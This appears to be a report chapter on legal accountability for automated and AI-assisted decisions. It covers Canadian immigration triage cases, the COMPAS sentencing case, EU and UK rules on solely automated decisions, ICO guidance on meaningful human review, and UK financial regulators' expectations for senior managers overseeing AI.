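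*Mehrara* involved a similar problem. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She applied to take a master's degree in management in Canada so that she could start again. The officer saw no logical progression in the plan and refused the application. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she preferred that view to Mehrara's detailed evidence.

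Mehrara's lawyers also wanted the court to examine Chinook. They filed a 1,105-page affidavit from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the technology. They argued that the tool had fettered the officer's discretion and that the court could not review the decision properly without the notes, risk indicators and spreadsheets she had seen in it. They also asked the court to stop presuming that officers who use Chinook have considered all the evidence.

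Battista rejected all of this. He called the fettering argument speculative and kept the presumption, though he thought an applicant could rebut it fairly easily if the reasons ignored important evidence. He regarded the officer's working notes as passing thoughts that her final reasons had replaced, and feared that review would become unworkable if judges had to examine every note. The missing material was irrelevant in this case because the error was plain from the reasons and had no proven link to Chinook.

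Risk indicators troubled Battista more. According to Tao's evidence, IRCC has a tool that scans incoming applications for patterns associated with past fraud, misrepresentation and other problems. A risk assessment officer decides whether to investigate a match, and the results go to the officer handling the application. Risk indicators from the tool can also appear in Chinook after approval. Battista accepted that problematic categories could raise concerns about bias, although there was also evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and the officer who handled it testified that she did not know what risk indicators were.

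He ended by cautioning that IRCC's practice of deleting the material its processing technology generates every day "may not reflect best practice", and that a court might need that material in other cases, especially those with risk indicators. CILA notes that the Federal Court had earlier left open, in *Ocran* (2022), whether a record was deficient without Chinook's spreadsheets.

So an applicant may have to show that the tool contributed to an error before its records become relevant, even though those records may be the only evidence of the tool's role. The department may also have deleted them by the time she asks. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that *Mehrara* entitles applicants to learn "not much at all" about the technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead of judicial review.

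Later rulings have not made such decisions easier to challenge. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes two. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the applicant argued that near-identical refusals for her whole family showed that the officer had left the decision to software. The court found the matching reasons natural because the family had relied on the same documents. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook, and the court said that a challenge to its use needs "clear evidence".

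IRCC responds that the officer's decision is what counts. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, it promises that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal, and that the department is "responsible for everything AI does". It told New Canadian Media, which published *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. IRCC also has a reason to keep the keywords it uses to identify risk secret, since publishing them could help people commit fraud.

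Critics think this leaves out what happens before the officer decides. Bellissimo (2026) argues in *Drawing the Line* that the important question is whether a system influences an officer's reasoning, even if it doesn't meet a technical definition of AI. The lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how automated triage classified them, and that their records contain no simple note of whether triage played a part. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary application. If that is right, the presumption that they have considered everything seems doubtful.

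The critics are right about the evidence, but their strongest claim, that hidden triage changes outcomes, is hard to test for the same reason applicants cannot prove it. No independent review has yet examined whether IRCC's newer triage system produces unequal results. Winning in court does not settle the matter either. In *Safarian*, *Khosravi* and *Mehrara*, the judge sent the case to a different officer but did not order IRCC to examine or change the tool.

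A refusal from February 2026 suggests how much disclosure can help. IRCC refused an application from Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the *Toronto Star*, reports that the decision described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI to support processing, but said that an officer had verified the content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The mistake would have been obvious anyway, but the disclosure gave her lawyer a likely explanation for it. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), IRCC reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider, so the case did not lead to a court ruling on generative AI.

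### Risk scores at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentencing decision and also set limits on the software tool the judge had consulted. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge read a report in which COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him a high risk. The developer treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed his answers and his criminal record. He argued that this denied him due process.

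The court upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen his scores and could check the facts that went into them, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. For later cases, the court ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. A report that includes the scores must warn the judge about their limits, including that they are based on group data and that some studies had raised questions about whether they overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

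Under these rules, judges receive a warning to be careful and defendants learn that a score exists. Visa applicants may not learn even that much about automated triage. The rules are less useful for detecting whether the score influenced the decision. A judge may sincerely believe that a high score made no difference, and the defendant has little chance of proving otherwise. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017.

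That same year, the Kansas Court of Appeals went further on disclosure in an unpublished decision, *State v. Walls*. The trial court had used a risk assessment to set the terms of a man's probation but had shown him only a summary. The appeals court held that he was entitled to see the full assessment, including the questions and answers behind his score, so that he could challenge any mistakes.

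## When a decision stops counting as human

In *Haghshenas* and *Loomis*, the judges accepted that a person had made the decision and asked whether it was sound. Data protection law has a test for whether a person really made the decision. If the human contribution was too slight, the law treats the outcome as an automated decision even though an employee approved it, and the person affected gains additional rights.

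An organisation remains responsible for a decision that fails the test. A bank is as responsible for an automated refusal as for one that its officer considered carefully. The test determines whether the bank could lawfully leave the decision to software and, if it did, what it owes the applicant.

### What "solely" means in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when a company may make a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The article expressly covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan. When a lender refuses credit, the effect is rarely disputed, because the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Most arguments are about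 whether there was a decision and whether it was solely automated.

A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, explain her side and contest the outcome. It must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that this means explaining the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer. Eric Loomis had no equivalent right when the developer of COMPAS kept the tool's method secret.

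Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision outside the article. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score, as a literal reading of "solely" would have allowed.

The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, not just a right people can invoke. A bank that automates refusals without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no applicant complains. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change this reading through its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025. The proposal would recast Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions, and let them rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made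 the decision. In October 2026, Rijo was still describing Article 22 in its original form.

### When the score is the decision

*SCHUFA* (2023) began when a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. The applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

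The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low, so the lender's staff seldom changed the result.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection that could leave applicants without an explanation of their score. If only the lender's final refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender usually couldn't explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

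The ruling covers a score only when the lender draws "strongly" on it, and the Court gave no percentage or other threshold for that. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may fall outside the ruling. The case also concerned a bureau that calculated scores for its own business and sold them to others. The bank in the loan example uses purchased software to score its own applicants, so *SCHUFA* does not by itself make the software company the decision-maker. But if the bank's officers nearly always follow the score, the ruling makes it much harder for the bank to describe it as a mere input.

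The Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* after the UK left the EU, so UK courts do not have to follow it, but they may take it into account.

### When the reviewer is a formality

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result by different reasoning in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this two years earlier. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and it regarded their part in the decisions as little more than symbolic.

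In *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice treated the software's production of the score as the decision. In the Uber case the court examined the decision Uber attributed to its staff, but wanted evidence about the people said to have made it. Companies that rely on human review should expect to have to prove it, since a driver cannot know what happened inside Uber's offices. A parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was more like *SCHUFA* because the court treated scores estimating a driver's likelihood of fraud as automated decisions whose logic Ola had to explain.

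The Dutch data protection authority later pursued Uber separately, after 171 French drivers complained about events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. In August 2026 it fined Uber almost €825 million for making unlawful automated decisions and telling drivers too little about them. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, Uber has ended the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

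Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The order matters because a suspended driver starts losing income at once. If a reviewer reinstates him a week later, software still decided that he would not work that week.

### The UK's new test

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

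Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. As before, the rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The larger change is that a UK company no longer needs to fit most automated decisions into one of three exceptions. It may make them if it provides four safeguards: informing the person about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply when a decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. So a bank that automates a loan refusal may break a prohibition in the EU but will usually comply in the UK if the safeguards work.

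Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore change the test for a whole class of decisions without a new Act.

Parliament set a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An officer who approves every recommendation unread has had that opportunity, so her decisions would pass this test. They should fail the general test, which depends on what she does with the opportunity.

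### What a reviewer must be able to do

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. It treats a decision as a conclusion that someone or something reaches after consideration or analysis, and that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter that sets out this test, contrasts two cases. A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card is not making a decision, because it is applying a rule the shop has already made. A lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before blocking a lease is making a decision, because it evaluates that person.

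For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the following:

- **Authority.** She must have the discretion to change the outcome and be able to use it in practice.
- **Timing.** She must review the case before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still alter it.
- **Understanding.** She must have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and must take account of the relevant data behind the decision.

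The ICO expects a human to review every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement, since it happens long before anyone applies, and neither does entering an applicant's details before the software assesses them. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

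Routine review by a person can be enough for a decision to count as human. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late several times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. Although the software detected the pattern, the manager decided how to respond, so the decision counts as human. By contrast, when a bank's system profiles a customer's spending and offers her a higher credit limit in real time, the decision is solely automated because nobody considers her case unless she complains.

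The requirement to understand the system may be the hardest for a bank to meet. The ICO accepts that profiling is often complex and that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge its results. A lending officer might read every file but have no idea why an applicant's score is low. Even if she has authority and reviews the case at the right time, she may be unable to tell whether the score already reflects the late payment she is about to hold against the applicant. The ICO's draft wording is open to argument about how much technical detail a reviewer needs. On a strict reading, her review would count for little, however diligent she is. On a more forgiving one, she would need to know only the system's general strengths and weaknesses.

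The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in its November report on online advertising. Even a final version would be the regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft also lays the groundwork for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

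### What employers thought they were doing

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026), published the same day, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their software only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones.

The employers typically used software to score candidates on written answers, games or personality tests. They told the ICO that a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through, and they considered this meaningful human involvement. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has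 been trained to review everyone, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

In the ICO's view, she has made a human decision about the greens and an automated one about the reds, even though she used the same tool for both. A company therefore cannot pass the test once for a whole system. It also means that the people who most need someone to question their score are the most likely to miss out on human judgement.

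Much of this is due to the volume of applications. One company in the study received about 10,000 applications a year for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes. Spending ten minutes on each application would take more than 200 eight-hour days. Employers buy these tools to avoid that work. The ICO's *Key findings* notes a tension between hiring efficiently and having people genuinely involved in every decision, which was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

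The boundary also produces odd results. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* treats a tool that rejects everyone below a minimum fit score as making automated decisions, even though a person chose the pass mark. If managers interview only the top-ranked candidates and reject the others without considering each application, those rejections are automated too. But a tool that rejects anyone who answers "no" when asked whether they may work in the UK makes no decision, because it only applies a fixed human rule.

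This distinction makes sense for a legal requirement to hold a permit or qualification, but less so for a crude rule. If a bank automatically refused everyone who had changed jobs in the past year, it could argue, on the ICO's reasoning, that it had made no automated decision. A model that weighed the job change against twenty other facts would trigger the safeguards, even though the applicant might prefer the model to the rule. She could still challenge the rule as unfair or discriminatory, but only under other law.

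The employers were volunteers, and the ICO examined their processes without carrying out an audit or measuring whether candidates suffered harm. Its findings cannot be used to estimate what share of UK employers misclassify their tools. They do show that well-meaning organisations can make this mistake, since an employer with something to hide had little reason to take part.

### Where other laws draw the line

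California's test is close to the UK's. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules will not apply to many bank loans, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law.

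Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set a broader test. It covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, so careful human review did not exempt a system. Legislators later postponed the Act to the end of June 2026 and continued to debate whether to replace it. The 2024 wording is therefore useful as an example of an alternative design, but it may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do now.

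The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their task. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 6(3), a supplier can take a system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A program that copies figures from bank statements into a table might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a model that predicts whether an applicant will default remains high-risk however carefully a lending officer reviews its output.

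Even a preparatory tool can affect a decision. Chinook prompted Justice Grammond's warning in *Khosravi*, although filling its columns sounds like a narrow procedural task. Whether a system materially influences a decision may depend on what information it doesn't show the decision-maker.

### Two lending officers

Suppose that two officers at the bank handle similar loan applications, and that the system recommends refusing both.

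The first officer reads the applicant's bank statements and explanation before she looks at the model's score. She knows the model tends to underrate people who have recently become self-employed, and she checks whether it has done so here. She has the power to approve the loan and has approved others against the system's advice. In this case she agrees with the recommendation, refuses the loan and writes down why.

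The second officer has the same job title and formal power as the first, but he opens the recommendation and clicks "agree." He has never overruled the system, and the bank's records show that he usually closes a file within seconds without opening the documents.

| Test | The officer who weighs the file | The officer who always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not automated, unless the score still largely determines the result | Automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies |
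| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Not automated | Automated, so the bank must provide the four safeguards |
| California's regulations | Not covered | Covered, unless the financial data exemption applies |
| Colorado's Act as passed in 2024 | Probably covered, because the score assisted the decision and could have changed it | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system is high-risk because it profiles applicants | The system is high-risk for the same reason |

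The second officer's perfect record of agreement is a warning sign, but not proof that the decisions were automated. A careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate model, and she should not have to overturn a few sound recommendations to prove her independence. Better evidence is what each officer read, how long it took, whether they understood the score, and whether anyone at the bank would have objected if they had departed from it. A log showing that an officer never opened the documents is much stronger evidence of automation than a high rate of agreement.

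Real officers will often fall between these two. Like the hiring manager with her reds and greens, an officer may study borderline applications but accept the system's result without review when the score is very low. The bank would then have made human decisions about the first group and automated decisions about the second. If it could not tell the two groups apart afterwards, it would have trouble knowing which applicants it owed the safeguards.

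The second applicant may have stronger specific rights. In the UK she can insist that a person at the bank intervene, and she can contest the result. An officer has already reviewed the first applicant's case, so Article 22C gives her neither right. That is reasonable if the review was good, but if it was barely adequate, she has no special right to another.

### The advantage of calling it support

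A threshold like this gives organisations a reason to label their systems "decision support". In the EU the label can take a company outside a prohibition, and in the UK it can spare the company from having to give notices, hear representations and carry out reviews. The company gains these advantages as soon as it adopts the label, and keeps them until someone checks what its staff do.

In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decision-making, though 10% of the large firms among them did. When the ICO assessed the likely effects of its draft guidance, it found that many organisations instead classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support" (*Update to automated decision making guidance*, 2026). The ICO infers that reported use is low because many systems keep some human involvement, and it does not accuse anyone of evasion.

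The recruitment study casts some doubt on that inference. Most employers in it also said they had human involvement, but the ICO found that this involvement often failed the legal test. If the same mistake is common elsewhere, the 1% figure partly measures what businesses believe about themselves. Another survey the ICO cites has this weakness too. In it, 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but the survey doesn't show whether the checker reads the file or glances at a colour.

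The share of AI systems that count as automated depends heavily on the definition. The ICO cites a Bank of England survey in which 55% of UK financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The share making solely automated decisions in the legal sense must lie between these figures, because a system with some human involvement may still meet the legal definition. The exact share depends on what the people involved actually do, which the survey did not measure.

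In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that presents a system in the best light by mentioning a human without explaining what that person does. They argue that the law encourages this. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to say that a human was "in the loop" without giving details. They find a similar problem in the GDPR, where some rights apply only to solely automated decisions.

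The incentive they describe is real, but their paper is conceptual and has no new data, so it cannot show how often companies act on that incentive. The ICO's study comes closer to evidence, and it points to misunderstanding at least as much as to deliberate relabelling. The difference matters for enforcement because clearer guidance may help an employer who has misread the test, while a company that chose the label for its advantages is more likely to respond to a fine like Uber's.

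People affected by a decision with human involvement still have protection under the GDPR, so Wilson and colleagues also overstate the loss when they suggest that such people may have none. The first loan applicant can still ask for a copy of her personal data. The bank must still process that data lawfully, fairly and transparently, keep it accurate, and assess the risks of any processing likely to endanger people's rights. Equality law applies to both officers' refusals. In its draft, the ICO reminds organisations that they remain responsible for complying with other data protection provisions and other laws.

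This is a good reply to the claim that relabelling puts a system beyond the law, but it does less to solve the practical problem. General duties do not give the applicant an express right to have a person reconsider her refusal, and she may struggle to use the rights she does have if nobody tells her that a score influenced the result. In the recruitment study, employers who did not think they were making automated decisions had not put the required safeguards in place, and the information they gave candidates did not fully explain the automation. However, the ICO found that many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a decision and involving a human.

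The UK's reform may weaken the incentive, because a company can now admit that it automates decisions and still act lawfully. The ICO tells employers to either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or automate openly and provide the safeguards. The second option may well be better for a candidate with a red score than a manager's glance, since she would at least learn what had happened and could ask a person to review the decision.

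A bank could offer an explanation and a review to every applicant it refuses, whichever officer handled the file. It would then have little to gain from calling a decision human, and applicants who wanted a review would not have to prove how long the officer spent on their case before asking for one.

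## What financial firms and senior managers answer for

Data protection law determines what the bank owes the applicant when software has refused her loan. Under financial regulation, an executive must also answer for the bank's lending if it breaks the rules, and in the UK the bank has to tell the regulator in advance who that executive is.

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other authorised financial firms since 2019. It grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, an example of Bovens's problem of many hands. Parliament responded by making firms assign responsibility for their activities to named individuals before anything went wrong. The firm remains responsible too, so a regulator can fine the firm, the manager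 or both.

### A name for each part of the business

A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before she starts the job. The firm's application must include a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she will manage. The firm must revise the statement if her role changes significantly. At the bank in the loan example, the statement for the head of retail lending would cover loans to individuals. It need not mention AI, because the scoring model is one of the tools her department uses to lend.

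The regime has no dedicated senior manager role for AI. In its *AI Update* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained that the executive in charge of operations is normally responsible for technology systems and the chief risk officer for risk controls, while any manager whose area uses AI is responsible for that use.

One model can concern several executives. The head of retail lending relies on its scores, the operations chief keeps the software running, and the chief risk officer oversees the checks on it. If the model becomes biased and nobody notices, each could argue that a colleague should have caught it. A dedicated AI manager would remove that excuse but might create a worse one, because the head of lending could then say that questioning the model was not her job. When the Bank of England and the FCA raised the idea of giving senior managers a specific responsibility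 for AI in a 2022 discussion paper, most respondents opposed it.

### What the regulator has to prove

A senior manager is not automatically liable when her firm breaks a rule. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can act against her for a breach in her area if it shows that:

- the firm contravened a regulatory requirement;
- she was, at the time, the senior manager responsible for the activity in which this happened;
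- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

Lawyers call this the duty of responsibility, and its last element is the reasonable steps test. Parliament legislated in 2013 to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

A mistaken loan refusal will rarely satisfy the first element, which is that the bank broke a rule, such as the Consumer Duty's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If the bank did break a rule, because its model had underrated self-employed applicants for a year, the FCA would ask what the head of retail lending knew, what she ought to have known, and what she did about it. Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA would compare her with a competent manager in the same role at the same time, without hindsight.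 She may delegate the monitoring of the model, but she must choose a suitable person and check that they are doing it.

The FCA can also act if a manager breaks one of its conduct rules for individuals or is knowingly concerned in the firm's breach. The penalties include fines and public censure, and the FCA can ban someone from working in the industry if it considers them unfit.

The most instructive case so far concerns a bank's change of computer platform, which did not involve AI. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers' accounts to a new platform run by Sabis, a technology company in the same corporate group. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable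 steps. It found that he had not made sure that TSB properly reassessed Sabis's ability to do the work or obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready. A manager who accepts a software company's word that its credit model is fair takes a similar risk.

### The Treasury Committee asks how much managers must understand

The FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that individuals in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. In its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Committee asked the FCA for detailed guidance before the end of the year. The guidance was to explain what the consumer protection rules mean for firms that use AI, and how well senior managers need to understand the systems in their areas (Reuters, 2026).

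The Committee also criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach and wanted them to run stress tests specific to AI. As the law firm HFW notes, the Committee cannot impose legal obligations, so the regulators were free to decline. But its request identified a real omission, because a manager who is told that she is accountable still has to guess whether she must be able to explain how a score is calculated or only know that someone competent has tested it.

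### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA had a wider inquiry under way. Its board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He drew on 140 written submissions and published his review on 6 July. Mills considers how well each part of financial regulation works at each level of his spectrum of human roles. Here are the five levels, applied to the bank's lending, with his findings on the Senior Managers Regime:

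| Level and human role | In the bank's lending | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The officer asks an AI tool to summarise bank statements | Effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | The officer and the system work through the application together | Effectively |
| 3. Consultant | The system recommends refusal and the officer decides | Effectively, though the officer may need to challenge the output |
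| 4. Approver | The system prepares the refusal and the officer authorises it | With increasing complexity, because oversight is harder |
| 5. Observer | The system refuses applications within set limits while staff monitor the results | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to evidence |

At the first three levels a person still decides, so a senior manager can use familiar methods of supervision, such as training the officers, reading a sample of their files and asking them to explain a refusal. At the last two she mostly supervises a system. Mills thinks the opacity of such systems, together with model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as customers and markets change), could make it hard for a regulator to identify who was really responsible, and could leave the responsible manager without meaningful control.

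Of the three things the FCA must prove, AI autonomy complicates only whether the manager took reasonable steps. It makes no difference to whether the bank broke a rule, and the statement of responsibilities names the same head of lending at level five as at level one. Because the FCA bears the burden of proof, the difficulty could help a manager as well as harm her. To act against her, the FCA would have to show what a competent person would have done about a system whose behaviour nobody can fully reconstruct.

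Mills is confident that the regime is robust at level three, but it is robust only if the bank's officers actually make the decisions. The levels describe how a firm designs a process, and staff may not follow the design. A lending officer who agrees with every recommendation within seconds is a consultant in the design, but he has no more influence on the result than an observer. Mills partly acknowledges this, warning that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or rely too readily on the model. He also describes level three in two ways, saying in one place that the human decides and in another that the AI leads while the human gives guidance.

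Mills thinks personal liability becomes more useful as competition over AI intensifies. A bank in a hurry to grow might accept fines as a business expense, but a manager who could lose her career has a reason to slow it down. No firm that responded to Mills argued for a different model of accountability, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, which they said would give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous systems. Mills thinks the pressure on managers might also ease because future models may be less opaque and better assurance tools could help managers check systems before and after launch, including those built by other companies.

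The Mills Review left the regime intact. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice later that year.

### Systems the firm did not build

A manager can take reasonable steps only if she can find out how a system behaves, which is harder when another company built it. The outsourcing rules already make clear that buying a system does not transfer responsibility to the supplier. In April 2026 the FCA published what it had learned from about 140 firms the year before. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA said firms face a "challenge" in assessing whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own approach to risk.

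On 26 October, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the FCA. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

In the regulators' previous survey, in 2024, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it only partially. The regulators attributed this largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether understanding has improved, but both suggest that firms' understanding is weaker for bought-in systems.

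Firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems. Outside companies supplied 39% of all AI systems firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those they classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). About a third of respondents said limited transparency held back their use of external AI.

These numbers look bad beside the TSB case, in which a manager paid a fine partly because he had accepted too little assurance from a supplier. However, a manager can test a model without knowing how it works. The bank could run last year's applications through the software and compare its recommendations with what the borrowers later did. It could also check whether refusal rates differ between groups of applicants, and repeat both tests every few months. The survey's findings on monitoring are therefore more worrying. DIGIT reports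 that 94% of firms that answered the full questionnaire had a firmwide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A policy would be a poor defence for a manager whose model had drifted if nobody had checked that it was being followed.

The survey also gives some idea of how far firms have moved along Mills's spectrum. Of those that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, and the same share used agents to support human decisions. Just 2% had agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. The pressure at level five may be closer than the 2% figure suggests, because some of these rule-bound agents could fit Mills's description of a system that acts within agreed limits while a human monitors it. Others may be simple workflows, and the survey's categories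 do not separate the two. For now, firms are keeping agents away from the most sensitive work. No more than 9% expected to let them execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year.

Of the 196 firms that responded to the survey, 105 completed the full questionnaire. All responses were self-reported, and firms with weak controls may have been less inclined to take part, so controls could be weaker overall than the survey suggests.

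### What the FCA published in October and November

On 19 October, ten weeks ahead of the Committee's deadline, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples came from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support.

The law firm Latham & Watkins, whose analysis appears in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), divides the guidance into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It expects closer scrutiny from supervisors and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026), which fits the survey published a week later.

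A bank does not break the law by departing from examples of this kind, but they can still matter in a dispute. A head of lending whose bank did what the FCA had described as poor practice would find it harder to argue that she had taken reasonable steps. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that some lawyers have warned that the FCA is preparing supervisory and enforcement action over failings it detected at more than 200 firms. The lawyers have a commercial interest in this prediction, since some of their clients would pay for advice about it.

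On 24 November the FCA turned to agents in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Besides restating that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, it set out what firms should be able to show that they understand, which Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, summarises as follows:

- how much autonomy the system has;
- what risks it creates;
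- what controls those risks need, both in real time and under stress.

This partly answers the Committee. It sets out which facts about a system a manager should have at hand, but not how deeply she must know them. For a lending agent, the requirement for real-time controls probably matters most. A quarterly report on refusals might be adequate when officers decide each case, but an agent that can refuse thousands of people in a day could do a lot of harm before the report arrives.

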